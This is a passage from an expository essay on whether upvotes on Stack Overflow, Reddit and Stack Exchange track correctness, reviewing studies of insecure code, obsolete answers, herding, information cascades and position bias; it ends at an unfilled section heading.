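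One popular fix replaces the TrustManager, the component that checks certificates, with a version whose checking methods are empty. Another line or two makes the program accept any server name. The error goes away and the program connects. The connection is still encrypted, but the program will now also open an encrypted connection to an impostor, such as whoever controls a café's wireless network, and send it the user's password. To find this fault, a reader would have to set up a fake server and check whether the program refuses it, and few people do that once their original problem has gone.

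Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, measured how Stack Overflow's users vote on code like this. They began with answers about Java and security and kept those whose code used a security library, which left 25,855 pieces of code. That was far too many to read, so they used a program that detects duplicated code and kept the 8,690 pieces that appeared at least twice in nearly the same form. They read all of these and marked each against a list of rules. Code was insecure if, for example, it accepted all certificates, contained a fixed encryption key, or relied on MD5, a method of fingerprinting data that attackers had already broken. An answer with any insecure piece of code counted as insecure. This gave 785 secure answers, 644 insecure ones, and 2,133 that had nothing to do with security.

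The table gives average vote scores. The last column is the p-value of a test for whether secure and insecure answers differ in score. A value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference.

| Type of code | Share of answers that were insecure | Mean score, secure | Mean score, insecure | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45% | 5 | 14 | 0.97 |
| SSL/TLS connections | 70% | 7 | 18 | 0.24 |
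| Encryption with one shared key | 46% | 5 | 7 | 0.29 |
| Encryption with a public and a private key | 6% | 5 | 8 | 0.17 |
| Hashing (fingerprinting data) | 29% | 5 | 14 | 0.26 |
| Random numbers | 48% | 1 | 21 | 0.04 |

SSL/TLS was the worst of the large categories, with 355 insecure answers out of 505. Insecure answers scored nearly three times as high on average, but the rank test used for the p-values found almost no tendency for them to outscore secure ones. The test compares every secure answer with every insecure one and measures how often the secure one scores higher, ignoring the size of the gap. If votes had nothing to do with security, that share would usually fall between about 47 and 53 per cent in samples of this size. A p-value of 0.97 means that it was almost exactly 50 per cent.

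The averages differ because a small number of insecure answers have very high scores. Twenty insecure answers with about 290 extra points each would produce the entire gap between 5 and 14. For a reader comparing two typical answers, the score was no better than chance at identifying the secure one. A reader who goes straight to the most popular answers may do worse than chance.

Random numbers are the only category with a significant difference, with insecure answers scoring higher than secure ones. Chen and colleagues report a Cliff's delta of 0.58, which means that the insecure answer had the higher score in about 79 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half. But the category holds only about 30 answers, 2 per cent of the total. With five categories to test, there is also a 23 per cent chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by luck.

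Pages with insecure answers had about twice as many views on average (36,580 against 18,713). More views bring more votes, so this difference could hide a preference for secure code. Adjusting for views would probably not change much, though, because a few very popular pages again account for most of the difference, and when pages were compared in pairs, the one with the insecure answer had more views only about 55 per cent of the time. A more important limitation is that the study compares answers to different questions. To know whether votes track correctness, we need to compare answers in the same thread, and we can't tell from these data whether voters rank secure answers above insecure ones there.

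An answer could also count as secure in this study without solving the problem. The largest group of secure duplicates was 65 copies of code for logging in to Facebook from an Android app. Most were relevant to the question but didn't fix the problem, and askers accepted 18 (28 per cent). The largest insecure group was 32 copies of code like the trust-all fix, and askers accepted 13 (41 per cent). Readers who gave the Facebook code few votes may have correctly judged that it didn't help them. Votes may therefore be a reasonable guide to whether an answer fixes the immediate problem, but not to whether it is safe.

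Other signals on the page didn't reliably distinguish secure answers from insecure ones either. Askers accepted 38 per cent of the secure answers and 37 per cent of the insecure ones. Of 208 answers by "trusted users", who have at least 20,000 reputation points, 71 were insecure. Chen and colleagues suggest that people earn much of their reputation in areas other than security. Of the 32 trust-all copies, 25 had no warning, six had a comment about the danger, and one told readers not to use the code in a finished product.

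Chen and colleagues attribute the votes for the trust-all code mainly to its simplicity. A safe solution requires a certificate from a recognised authority, or extra code that accepts only the company's own certificate. A programmer with a deadline is likely to prefer a few lines that work immediately. Appearance may matter too. In an experiment described in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025), surface features influenced which snippets people chose, whether or not the code was secure. An earlier study of Java security questions, reported in The Register's *Java security plagued by crappy docs, complex APIs, bad advice* (2017), also found answers that recommended trusting all certificates, and others that recommended switching off a check that stops malicious websites from acting in a logged-in user's name. Askers sometimes accepted a wrong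 answer from a high-reputation user over a better one from a low-reputation user.

Some of the insecure answers were reasonable at the time. Six of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009 used MD5, and voters then had less reason to object. But new answers recommending MD5 peaked in 2014, two years after attackers had exploited its weakness in the well-known Flame malware. For these later answers, the problem was the voters' knowledge rather than the age of the answer.

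These mistakes have consequences outside the site. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which Felix Fischer, one of their co-authors, and others found insecure code from Stack Overflow in 196,403 Android apps. Attackers had broken into several well-known apps that contained this code and stolen data such as passwords and credit card numbers.

The data are now several years old, and answers change as people edit them. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six earlier studies of security on the site with newer data, and four gave significantly different results. In Python, for example, the share of accepted answers with insecure code fell from 9.8 per cent to 2.2 per cent. The two studies with stable results both examined the misuse of cryptography in Java, the subject closest to that of Chen and colleagues. Their study was not among the six, but its main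 finding has probably held up better than most.

One of the repeated studies compared accepted answers with others, using a tool that marks an answer as insecure when its editing history contains certain kinds of change, such as a change to a security-sensitive function. The tool marked 1.67 per cent of accepted answers and 1.99 per cent of the others in the original data, and 7.72 and 6.61 per cent in the newer data. But when Jallow and Bugiel checked a sample by hand, only 11 per cent of the marked answers were insecure. The figures are consistent with accepted answers being no safer than others, but they are very weak evidence for it.

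### Code that works once

A quick trial can miss other problems besides security flaws. A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of operations it offers to other programs, and many of these operations have rules for correct use. For example, a program that opens a file should close it afterwards. Code that never closes the file works when a reader tries it, but a server that runs it thousands of times a day may reach its limit on open files and crash.

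Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018), in *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, automatically checked Stack Overflow posts for misused Java operations. Their tool searched more than 380,000 Java projects on the code-sharing site GitHub for the usual way of calling 100 operations, such as always closing a file after writing to it. After checking the resulting patterns by hand, they kept 180 and compared them with the code in 217,818 posts. About 31 per cent of the posts contained a possible misuse, which could cause crashes or gradually use up resources such as memory. Upvoted or accepted posts were not necessarily more reliable than the rest. Another write-up of the project, with a higher overall rate, gives a misuse rate of 51 per cent for upvoted or accepted posts and 50 per cent for the others. Among the upvoted or accepted posts in that write-up, there was no strong relationship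 between score and misuse.

The researchers examined 400 of the posts the tool had flagged and judged about three quarters of the warnings justified, which would put the true rate of misuse nearer 23 per cent, not counting cases the tool missed. Most false alarms involved code that was correct but unusual. Errors at this rate would shrink any difference between upvoted and other posts but not eliminate it, so the lack of a difference is fairly good evidence that votes don't measure this kind of quality.

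Some true cases may not be errors in the answer. Someone explaining how to write to a file may leave out the error handling to keep the example short, expecting readers to add it. The answer is correct for experienced readers, who will add it, but a beginner may paste the code unchanged. If most voters are experienced, they may upvote an answer that is fine for them but harmful to beginners who rely on the score.

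### Code that used to work

An answer can also become wrong after people have voted on it. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) covers 52,177 answers with a comment containing a word such as "deprecated", "outdated" or "obsolete". It separates legacy answers, which still work but are no longer recommended, from invalid answers, which no longer work. Readers who try an invalid answer will usually get an error, but those who use a legacy answer may not notice a problem, even when the old method is now unsafe.

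The study found that 58.4 per cent of the critical comments came within 24 hours of the answer, so the answers they criticised were probably already out of date when posted. In one example, an answerer recommended an obsolete operation, a commenter pointed this out within two minutes, and the answerer corrected the text. Many answerers had learned the subject years earlier and did not know that anything had changed, and voters who had learned it at the same time may not have known either.

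The 58.4 per cent figure covers only answers that a commenter called obsolete, and new answers get more attention from knowledgeable people than six-year-old ones. Answers that go out of date after everyone has stopped looking at them are missing from the sample, so the share of all obsolete answers that were already obsolete when posted is probably lower. The method for finding obsolete answers was also 75 per cent accurate, since some comments used the words in another sense or only predicted that an answer would become obsolete.

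Criticism usually did not lead to a correction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read a random sample of 669 answers that really were obsolete and found that only 20.5 per cent were ever updated. Users who did respond, by editing the answer or posting a new one, took 118 days on average. Across the full set, 44.1 per cent of the obsolete answers were accepted answers, and the researchers found no case in which the asker later accepted a different one. Accepted answers were edited somewhat more often than the others (30.7 per cent against 24.8 per cent), though these figures include edits unrelated to obsolescence.

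The same thing happens with security warnings on a larger scale. Jallow and Bugiel counted about four million comments that raised a security matter, on 3.1 million posts. Only 98,139 of those posts, or 3 per cent, received an edit that addressed security. The program that classified the comments relies on keywords and may have counted many harmless ones, so the real gap is probably smaller. Even so, many commenters seem to point out faults without anyone changing the answer.

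When an answer goes out of date, its score changes even more slowly than its text. An answer with 400 points needs 400 downvotes to return to zero, and most readers who discover the fault will move on to the next answer or upvote the comment that warned them.

### Changing the sorting rule

Stack Overflow stopped pinning accepted answers in 2021 as part of its Outdated Answers project, after users had asked for the change almost every year since 2013. When the other sites in its network could choose, 28 wanted to remove the pin and 10 wanted to keep it, according to a list compiled by users. One of the 10 was a puzzle site, where the asker normally knows the solution, so the asker's choice of accepted answer is better evidence of correctness than votes are.

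A user in the discussion made a more general case for the tick, arguing that the asker has the problem and so has a reason to try the solution, whereas other people often upvote an answer that only looks convincing. If that is right, a tick shows that someone tested the answer, which even a high score may not. The argument is plausible for answers that don't run, but it fails for hidden errors because the asker makes the same quick trial as everybody else. Chen and colleagues found that askers accepted secure and insecure answers at almost the same rate. Neither acceptance nor score is informative about hidden errors, so sorting by score instead of acceptance doesn't help readers avoid them.

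The change is more promising for outdated answers, because new readers keep voting long after the asker has left. Scores can therefore reflect new information, although an old answer's lead may take years to disappear. The "Trending" sort reduces the effect of that lead by giving recent votes more weight.

Suppose a vote loses half its weight each year. An answer that gathered 400 points six years ago now counts for about 6. A newer answer that received 10 points over the past year counts for about 7 and ranks above it. But if the old answer also received 20 points in the past year, it counts for about 21 and stays ahead. The rule removes the advantage of age only when recent voters have stopped upvoting the old answer, so it works well for methods that now produce an error message. It doesn't help with the trust-all fix, which still makes the error disappear and still gets upvotes from people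 who have just tried it.

### Where nobody can run a test

People who ask about a skin complaint on Reddit usually post a photograph. Voters can't examine the skin or take a sample, so their ability to judge answers depends almost entirely on cases they remember or have had themselves. The asker may eventually learn whether the advice worked, but many rashes clear up without treatment, which makes useless remedies look effective.

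For *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023), Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues collected 300 such threads, half from a large skin-care forum and half from a small forum for questions to dermatologists. From each thread they took the highest-voted comment that named a diagnosis. Three board-certified dermatologists looked at the photograph and the asker's description, gave their own diagnosis and graded the comment from 1 to 5. The average grade was 3.28 for accuracy and 3.30 for appropriateness. The average was 2.33 for how misleading or dangerous the comment might be, where 5 is the worst.

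In 31 per cent of threads, the top comment named a diagnosis that none of the three dermatologists gave. The other 69 per cent is a generous estimate of how often the top comment was right, because the comment only had to match one of the three. The dermatologists could also see the comment when making their diagnoses, which may have influenced them.

The dermatologists themselves all gave the same diagnosis in only 52.3 per cent of threads, although their average confidence was 4 out of 5. Poor photographs explain part of this. The graders rated image quality 2.82 out of 4 on average and recommended a visit to a dermatologist in 88.6 per cent of their assessments. The paper cites studies in which doctors supplied the photographs and agreement was often higher. Five dermatologists agreed in 79 per cent of cases in one study, and agreement among three ranged from 44 to 70 per cent in another.

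The top diagnostic comments were mediocre on average, with a mean grade of 3.28, but the dermatologists graded no lower-ranked comments, so it's unclear whether votes helped. If the lower-ranked comments would have averaged 2.5, the votes were picking out better advice, but if they would have averaged 3.5, readers would have done better to ignore the votes. Researchers would need to grade every diagnostic comment in a thread against something more reliable than a diagnosis from a photograph, such as the result of a later examination in a clinic. Otherwise, a correct ranking would look wrong wherever the graders had misdiagnosed the patient.

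## How earlier votes and position shape later votes

Readers of a Stack Overflow page see an answer's score before they read the answer, and they see the highest-scoring answers first. The score can influence their votes, which is called herding. There can also be position bias, where answers higher on the page get extra votes because more people read them. As a result, 300 votes can contain much less information than 300 independent judgements would.

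### What lost independence costs

Statisticians have a standard formula for the loss. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two voters' errors, which is 0 if voters are independent and 1 if they always err together. Then n votes are worth only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The formula comes from comparing variances. If each vote has variance s², the average of n votes has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent votes has variance s²/m, and the two are equal when m is the number above.

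| Correlation between voters | 10 votes count as | 100 votes count as | 1,000 votes count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A correlation of 0.1 between votes is hard to notice. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a voter errs 46 per cent of the time when another voter got the same comment wrong and 36 per cent of the time when the other got it right. Yet 100 such votes count as about nine independent votes, and no number of them counts as more than ten, because the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, as votes are added. The majority verdict of 101 independent, equally competent voters is right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for nine.

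The formula is only a rough guide to majorities because it matches the variance of the average rather than the chance of being right. It still comes close in the earlier example of readers who learned from the same documentation. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.026, so even a huge crowd of them counts as about 38 independent voters. With the same competence, 38 independent voters would be right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with the crowd's true limit of 80 per cent. Visible scores can add to the correlation, even among voters who learned from different sources.

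### How a crowd can settle on the wrong answer

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described an extreme case of earlier choices shaping later ones, now called an information cascade. They showed that when sensible people can see each other's choices, the choices after the first few may add no new information.

Suppose readers vote one after another on a comment that is as likely to be right as wrong. Each reader's private impression of the comment is accurate 70 per cent of the time. Each also sees the earlier votes in order, wants to vote correctly, and tosses a coin when the evidence is evenly balanced. Say the comment is in fact right.

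The first reader has only their own impression and upvotes with probability 0.7. If the second reader's impression agrees with that vote, they vote the same way. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and they toss a coin. The first two votes are therefore both upvotes with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15), or 59.5 per cent, and both downvotes with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35), or 19.5 per cent. In the other 21 per cent of cases the votes split, and the third reader is in the same position as the first.

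After two upvotes, the third reader should upvote even if their own impression is negative. The first vote certainly reflected the voter's own impression and the second probably did, so together they outweigh one contrary impression. The fourth reader knows the third would have upvoted anyway, so they learn nothing from that vote and upvote for the same reason, as does everyone after them. Later votes no longer depend on readers' own impressions after two votes 79 per cent of the time, and after four votes 96 per cent of the time.

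The crowd settles on the right verdict with probability 59.5/(59.5 + 19.5), or 75 per cent, however many more readers vote. A majority of three readers who voted without seeing each other's votes would be right 78 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 would almost never be wrong. The 75 per cent figure assumes that readers toss a coin when the evidence balances. If they trust their own impression instead, it rises to 84 per cent, but adding voters still doesn't improve it.

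In such a cascade, a score of 200 deserves no more trust than a score of 2, because the public evidence stays at odds of about 3 to 1. A reader whose impressions are accurate 80 per cent of the time has private evidence at odds of 4 to 1, and so would downvote an answer that seemed wrong. Technical sites have many readers who are at least this well informed, because anyone who runs the code and sees it crash has even stronger evidence. Cascades should therefore end quickly when an answer plainly fails, but they could last much longer when the error is hidden.

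Real comment pages differ from the model. They show a vote total but not the sequence of votes, most readers never vote, and few people reason this carefully about what others must have known. The model shows that herding can ruin a crowd's judgement even when every member is sensible, but it can't be used to estimate how much herding happens.

### One planted upvote

Measuring herding is difficult because a comment that has many upvotes and goes on to get more may simply be good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, solved this by assigning votes at random, so the votes were unrelated to the comments' quality. They worked with an unnamed news site similar to Reddit and, according to MIT News, altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months. Some comments received a planted upvote and others a planted downvote, and the researchers compared both groups with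 comments they had left alone.

A planted upvote made the next viewer 32 per cent more likely to upvote the comment. This is a relative increase, so if 5 in 100 viewers would otherwise have upvoted, between 6 and 7 would. The effect accumulated, and these comments ended with ratings 25 per cent higher on average and were 30 per cent more likely to end with a very high rating.

Planted downvotes had no such lasting effect. They attracted further downvotes, but they attracted even more upvotes from people who apparently thought the rating unfair, and the final ratings were about the same as without them. Duncan Watts, who has run similar experiments on popular music, suggested to MIT News that the asymmetry might come from a general tendency towards positivity on the site. If so, the asymmetry may differ on other sites. Stack Overflow deducts reputation from users who downvote an answer, so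 its voters probably lean towards upvotes as well, but nobody has run this experiment there.

In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor concludes that changed opinion accounts for at least part of the planted votes' effect. To check whether the votes had simply drawn different people into voting, the team followed the same users over time and saw whether each one upvoted, downvoted or abstained. The planted votes did attract more voting, but there was little sign that they attracted a more positive kind of voter. Within the same groups of users, the proportion of upvotes changed.

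A 25 per cent error matters most to a ranking when scores are close. A comment that would have reached 10 points reaches 12 or 13 and passes a better one with 11, but not one with 20. For some comments, an early vote made a much larger difference than the average. Cheating is also easy, since an author needs only one friend or second account to get the whole effect.

Herding also depended on the subject. It appeared under politics, culture and society, and business, but not under economics, IT, general news or "fun". In the MIT News article, the economist Matthew Jackson asked whether the difference has to do with how subjective or emotional a topic is. One possible explanation, suggested by the cascade model, is that readers who know enough about computers to have a firm view of a comment have less reason to consult the score. But the IT comments were remarks on news stories, not solutions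 to programming problems. Each topic also contained only part of the sample, so the study could have missed a small effect.

### The top of the page

Position bias can keep a better answer below a worse one even when every voter judges honestly and independently. Suppose that every visitor reads the top answer and 10 per cent of them upvote it. Half the visitors go on to the next answer, which is better, and 15 per cent of those readers upvote it. After 1,000 visitors the scores are 100 and 75, and the gap keeps growing. The lower answer would need upvotes from more than 20 per cent of its readers to catch up.

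The effect of position is hard to separate from herding on sites that sort by score, because answers with more votes also appear higher on the page. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) tried to separate the two in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, using the complete records of three Stack Exchange sites (Math Stack Exchange, Super User and one about the English language).

Dev and colleagues used the delay before each answer was posted, and the order in which answers arrived, to isolate the part of an early lead that doesn't depend on quality. If two answers are equally good, one posted an hour after the question will collect more of the first votes than one posted a day later, because it has been there longer. If it also gains more votes from then on, the head start is the likely cause. The researchers then estimated how much an answer's early votes and its resulting position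 each affected its later votes. The table gives the results when "early" means the first 5 per cent of a question's votes, alongside those of a plain regression, which doesn't separate an early lead from quality. Larger numbers mean a larger effect.

| Site | Early votes, plain regression | Early votes, causal estimate | Position, plain regression | Position, causal estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
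| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Math | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

The plain regression's estimate of the effect of early votes is about twice the corrected one, because good answers attract votes both early and late. About half of the apparent snowballing is therefore due to quality. Early votes and position both have their largest effects on Super User, and the causal effect of early votes is smallest on Math. By these figures, position matters about two and a half times as much on Super User as on Math, or about twice as much when "early" means the first 30 per cent of votes. The estimates shrink as that window widens, which Dev and colleagues take as a sign that the first few votes have disproportionate influence.

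The causal reading depends on the untestable assumption that arrival time affects later votes only through early votes and position. This assumption could fail because later answers may improve on earlier ones and experts tend to answer quickly, although Dev and colleagues allowed for the answerer's reputation. The position figures need extra caution. The paper's worked example numbers positions from 1 at the top to 3 at the bottom, so a positive effect would mean that lower answers gained more votes. Dev and colleagues presumably reversed the scale for the regression. If they did not, the estimate may be positive because only popular questions have a fifth or sixth answer.

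Dev and colleagues applied a similar method to the badges shown beside an answerer's name. Gold badges, the rarest kind, raised an answer's votes by 1.6 to 2.2 times as much as a plain regression implies, while the answerer's reputation score had only a small effect. The effect of gold badges was about twice as large on the English site as on Math.

Readers seem to rely on such cues more when there is more to read. *The Myopia of Crowds*, the study of 250 Stack Exchange communities that found voters favouring accepted answers, also modelled which answer people vote for. The model used each answer's features just before every vote, including its score, place on the page, length, age, readability and links, as well as the answerer's reputation. The strongest predictors were the answer's place on the page and its share of all the words there. Reputation, links and readability mattered little.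 Word count itself had a slightly negative effect, which suggests that voters notice answers that fill the screen but don't want long answers as such.

The researchers fitted the model to votes up to the end of 2013 and tested it on which answers people chose in 2014. The score is how often the model ranked a chosen answer above one that nobody chose, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose towards 0.9 as the number of answers grew. With many answers on the page, a model that used only their order did about as well as the full one.

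The researchers conclude that voters faced with a long page stop weighing the answers and take shortcuts. Their evidence fits this but doesn't prove it. A top answer may attract votes because it deserves them, and the preprint version of *The Myopia of Crowds* acknowledges that the analysis can't fully separate the effect of shortcuts from that of quality. Page order also seems to matter more as answers multiply partly because the researchers divided an answer's place by the number of answers. Without that step, they report, the effect of page order would fall as answers multiply. This problem doesn't affect the result for an answer's share of the words. Voters who arrive late, when there are many answers, may also simply be less careful people.

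The clearest test would be to collect votes from people who can't see scores or rankings. Dev and colleagues describe such a test, a game built by Maria Glenski and others in which players chose between 400 pairs of Reddit images without seeing scores or rankings. The images' scores did not predict the players' preferences very well. This shows that scores can be a poor guide even to voters' own taste, but the game didn't test factual correctness, because images have no correct answer.

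Dev and colleagues discuss three ways sites could reduce this bias: hiding the score until a reader has voted, opening voting only after several answers have arrived, and showing answers in random order. Random order gives the least biased votes, but it makes every visitor read through the poor answers. *The Myopia of Crowds* suggests keeping the order random only until there are enough votes to tell good answers from poor ones. That would help newer answers compete fairly, although the earliest readers would lose some time.

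### Estimating quality from the order of the votes

A site that has already collected biased votes can try to correct them afterwards. The record of when each vote came helps, because an upvote on an answer at the bottom of the page with a poor score is less likely to be due to herding or position than an upvote on the leader. Lee, Jin and Mimno (2016), in *Beyond Exchangeability*, built a model on this idea, and Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, extended it. In their version, the probability that a vote on an answer is an upvote is

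s( q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D) )

Here s is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each answer, q is its quality, R is the share of upvotes among its existing votes, L is its length relative to the other answers, and D is its place on the page, with 1 at the top. λ and β measure how strongly voters across the whole site respond to earlier votes and to position, and ν measures how strongly voters on each question respond to length.

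In an invented example that ignores length, an answer has q = 0, λ is 2 and β is 1. Its probability of getting an upvote is 0.92 at the top of the page with only upvotes so far, but 0.77 in fourth place with an even split of votes. Liu and colleagues start from the observed votes, find the values of q, λ, ν and β that best explain them, and then calculate how people would have voted if each answer had appeared with the range of positions and earlier votes typical of the site.

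In a small test of the model, two answers each get three upvotes, one always in first place and the other always in second. The model gives the second-place answer a slightly higher quality score (0.486 against 0.466). In another test, two answers each end with three upvotes and three downvotes. One gets all its upvotes before its downvotes, and the other gets them alternately. The model rates the one with the early upvotes lower (−0.146 against −0.118), because its later voters downvoted it despite a clear majority of upvotes.

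"Quality" in this model means whatever makes people upvote, apart from earlier votes, position and length, so the popular trust-all fix for Java would have high quality. The model also leaves out people who read an answer without voting. It corrects for position's effect on whether a vote is positive, but much of position bias comes from readers who never reach the lower answers.

### How well the votes agreed with a language model

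Liu and colleagues tested their method on Stack Exchange data up to October 2022. They kept only questions with at least five answers besides the accepted one, and analysed the 120 largest communities that remained. Since nobody knows the true quality of these answers, they had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rate each answer's helpfulness on a scale from −1 to 1. They gave the model the question, the answer and four of the comments on the answer.

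The table shows how closely GPT-4o's ratings agree with the ranking by vote score and with the rankings produced by the 2016 and 2025 models. Each value is Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings, averaged over the questions in a community. The last two rows are for "meta" sites, where users discuss how their community should run.

| Community | Vote score | 2016 model | 2025 model |
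|---|---|---|---|
| ReactJS (part of Stack Overflow) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Ask Ubuntu | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| MathOverflow | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Theoretical computer science | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Politics | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Philosophy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics, meta | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Code golf, meta | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

These correlations are weak. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.08 means that votes and GPT-4o put two answers in the same order 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For MathOverflow the figure is 55 per cent. The correlations are no stronger in the technical communities than in politics and philosophy, although they should be if GPT-4o were measuring correctness and votes tracked it best where readers can check.

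The adjustment helps, most of all in politics, where agreement rises to 63 per cent of pairs. The improvement in tau over plain votes is statistically clear for ReactJS, Ask Ubuntu and politics, but not for the other five communities. Across all 120 communities, the adjusted order had the higher tau in 81 per cent, and in the rest the plain vote order agreed with GPT-4o at least as well. Some of the gain may be unrelated to herding, because the model estimates the chance that a vote on an answer is an upvote, which removes the advantage that old or much-visited answers have in a simple total.

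Liu and colleagues also measured quality by the tone of the comments under an answer. The vote order agreed with this measure even less, with taus between 0.03 and 0.17, compared with 0.09 to 0.17 for the adjusted order. Comments aren't an independent check, because the people who write them see the scores too.

Liu and colleagues simulated voting on answers of known quality, using the strengths of herding and position bias they had estimated for each community. The vote order agreed with true quality at a tau of 0.28 in the simulated MathOverflow and 0.38 in the simulated politics site. Even when voters recognise quality, these biases and the luck of the early votes leave the ranking far from perfect. The taus with GPT-4o's ratings are lower still, so something else is weakening the agreement, and an obvious possible cause is the ratings themselves.

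GPT-4o rated helpfulness rather than correctness, and an answer can be correct but terse, or helpful in tone but wrong. Liu and colleagues justify using GPT-4o by citing a study in which GPT-4 did well on a benchmark of general questions, which is weak evidence of an ability to judge research mathematics. They did not have experts check a sample of the ratings. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, is also far behind current ones. The weak correlations may therefore reflect noise in GPT-4o's ratings as much as unreliable votes.

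The study also leaves out questions with fewer than five answers, which are most of the questions on these sites. This excludes threads with one right answer and one wrong one, where votes might track correctness well. Questions that attract more answers are often requests for opinions or recommendations. For example, the question that Liu and colleagues print to illustrate their instructions to GPT-4o asks for a good book on Lie groups, a topic in advanced mathematics, and has no correct answer. The study is good evidence that position and herding distort votes on long threads, but only weak evidence about how often the top answer is true.

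### Conformity or agreement?

Liu and colleagues also mapped the 120 communities by how much voters conform to the majority and how sensitive they are to an answer's position on the page. Mathematical sites, including MathOverflow and the statistics site, combine high conformity with low sensitivity to position. Programming communities such as ReactJS and Ask Ubuntu respond strongly to the answers at the top of the page, which Liu and colleagues attribute to these communities' need for current, practical solutions. Meta sites score low on both measures. Politics and philosophy lie near the religious communities, with low conformity but high sensitivity to position.

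This seems to contradict the 2013 experiment, in which political comments showed herding and IT comments did not. If mathematicians follow earlier votes more than people discussing politics do, the case for trusting votes on technical sites looks weak.

The most likely explanation is that the map's conformity measure counts all agreement, whether voters copy each other or independently reach the same judgement. For each vote, Liu and colleagues take the estimated odds that the voter sides with the majority so far, and average these over the site. The odds include the effect of the answer's quality. Suppose voters on two sites never look at the scores. On one site, 95 per cent of voters upvote each answer because it is plainly sound, so the odds of siding with the majority are about 19 to 1. On the other, people disagree and 70 per cent upvote, so the odds are about 2.3 to 1. By this measure,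 the first site is about eight times as conformist, although there is no herding on either.

A culture of generous voting would have the same effect. Lee and colleagues, who defined the measure, note that positive votes dominate in every community they studied, and a site where people rarely downvote will score as conformist whatever its members think. MathOverflow also ranks differently on their map, with less conformity than the theoretical computer science site, so a community's place depends partly on the model and the data.

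The 2013 experiment measured only how people respond to a vote that carries no information. Dev and colleagues tried to estimate the same effect on three sites, and found that early votes had the smallest effect on Math. This supports the view that mathematicians agree mostly because they recognise the same answers as right. The result doesn't extend to all technical subjects, because early votes had the largest effect on Super User. Many of that site's visitors are probably ordinary computer users who can't judge an explanation without trying it, so they may trust an answer because it has upvotes.

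Differences between the sites' users may matter too. Political comments on a news site are mostly opinions, whereas users of Stack Exchange's politics site answer questions about how governments and elections work, so comparing the two as "politics" may be a mistake. The best way to settle the question would be to repeat the experiment on a technical site, planting votes on answers that experts had already marked as right or wrong. It would be much more worrying if planted upvotes raised the scores of only the wrong answers than if they raised all scores equally.

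### When voters explain themselves

An upvote alone doesn't show whether the voter checked the answer or went along with others. Votes on who becomes a Wikipedia administrator give more evidence of this, because voters sign them and usually add a short reason. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 198,275 of these votes from 4,003 elections between 2003 and 2013. A program scored each reason for how specific and confident it was, whether the voter cited evidence such as particular edits or policies, and whether the voter deferred to others with phrases like "per above".

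From the first voter in an election to the last, deferential language in voters' reasons increased by 0.12 standard deviations and references to evidence fell by 0.08. These changes are small, but they remained when Chen and colleagues compared the same voter's early and late votes, so they aren't explained by some people habitually voting late. The pattern was weaker among experienced editors at the centre of the community.

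Voters deferred more as time passed because of how much earlier voters had written, not because of the visible majority. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for the amount of earlier writing, a voter's place in the voting order had practically no effect. People seem to write less when others have already made the case. Deference also grew more in close elections than in landslides. If voters were following the tally, the effect should have been strongest in landslides.

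This kind of deference may be harmless. Some people who write "per above" have read the evidence an earlier voter posted and found it convincing, so they have judged the candidate even though they add nothing to the record, while others write it without reading anything. Chen and colleagues can't tell these voters apart, and they have not yet had people check the program's scoring by hand. In either case, the later votes rest on the same few pieces of evidence, like the votes of programmers who all read the same manual, so 80 supporters may represent only a handful of separate investigations.

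The elections don't seem to have gone wrong as a result. Among 1,902 successful candidates, those whose supporters gave thinner reasons were about as active as administrators afterwards and lost the role for misconduct no more often. So a crowd can rank candidates soundly even when the size of the majority exaggerates how many people looked into them. But activity and keeping the role are crude measures of a good administrator. Wikipedia also has senior editors who read the discussion before deciding close cases, whereas nobody does this for comments sorted by score.

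## What voters reward besides correctness

Wikipedia voters usually explain their votes, but people who upvote a comment don't, and their reasons vary. They may think the comment is true, find it helpful or funny, share its opinion, or admire how it is written. Condorcet's theorem covers only votes cast because the voter thinks the comment is true. If votes cast for other reasons make up much of the score, a wrong answer can rank first even when voters are competent, vote independently and read the whole page.

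### An upvote can mean several things

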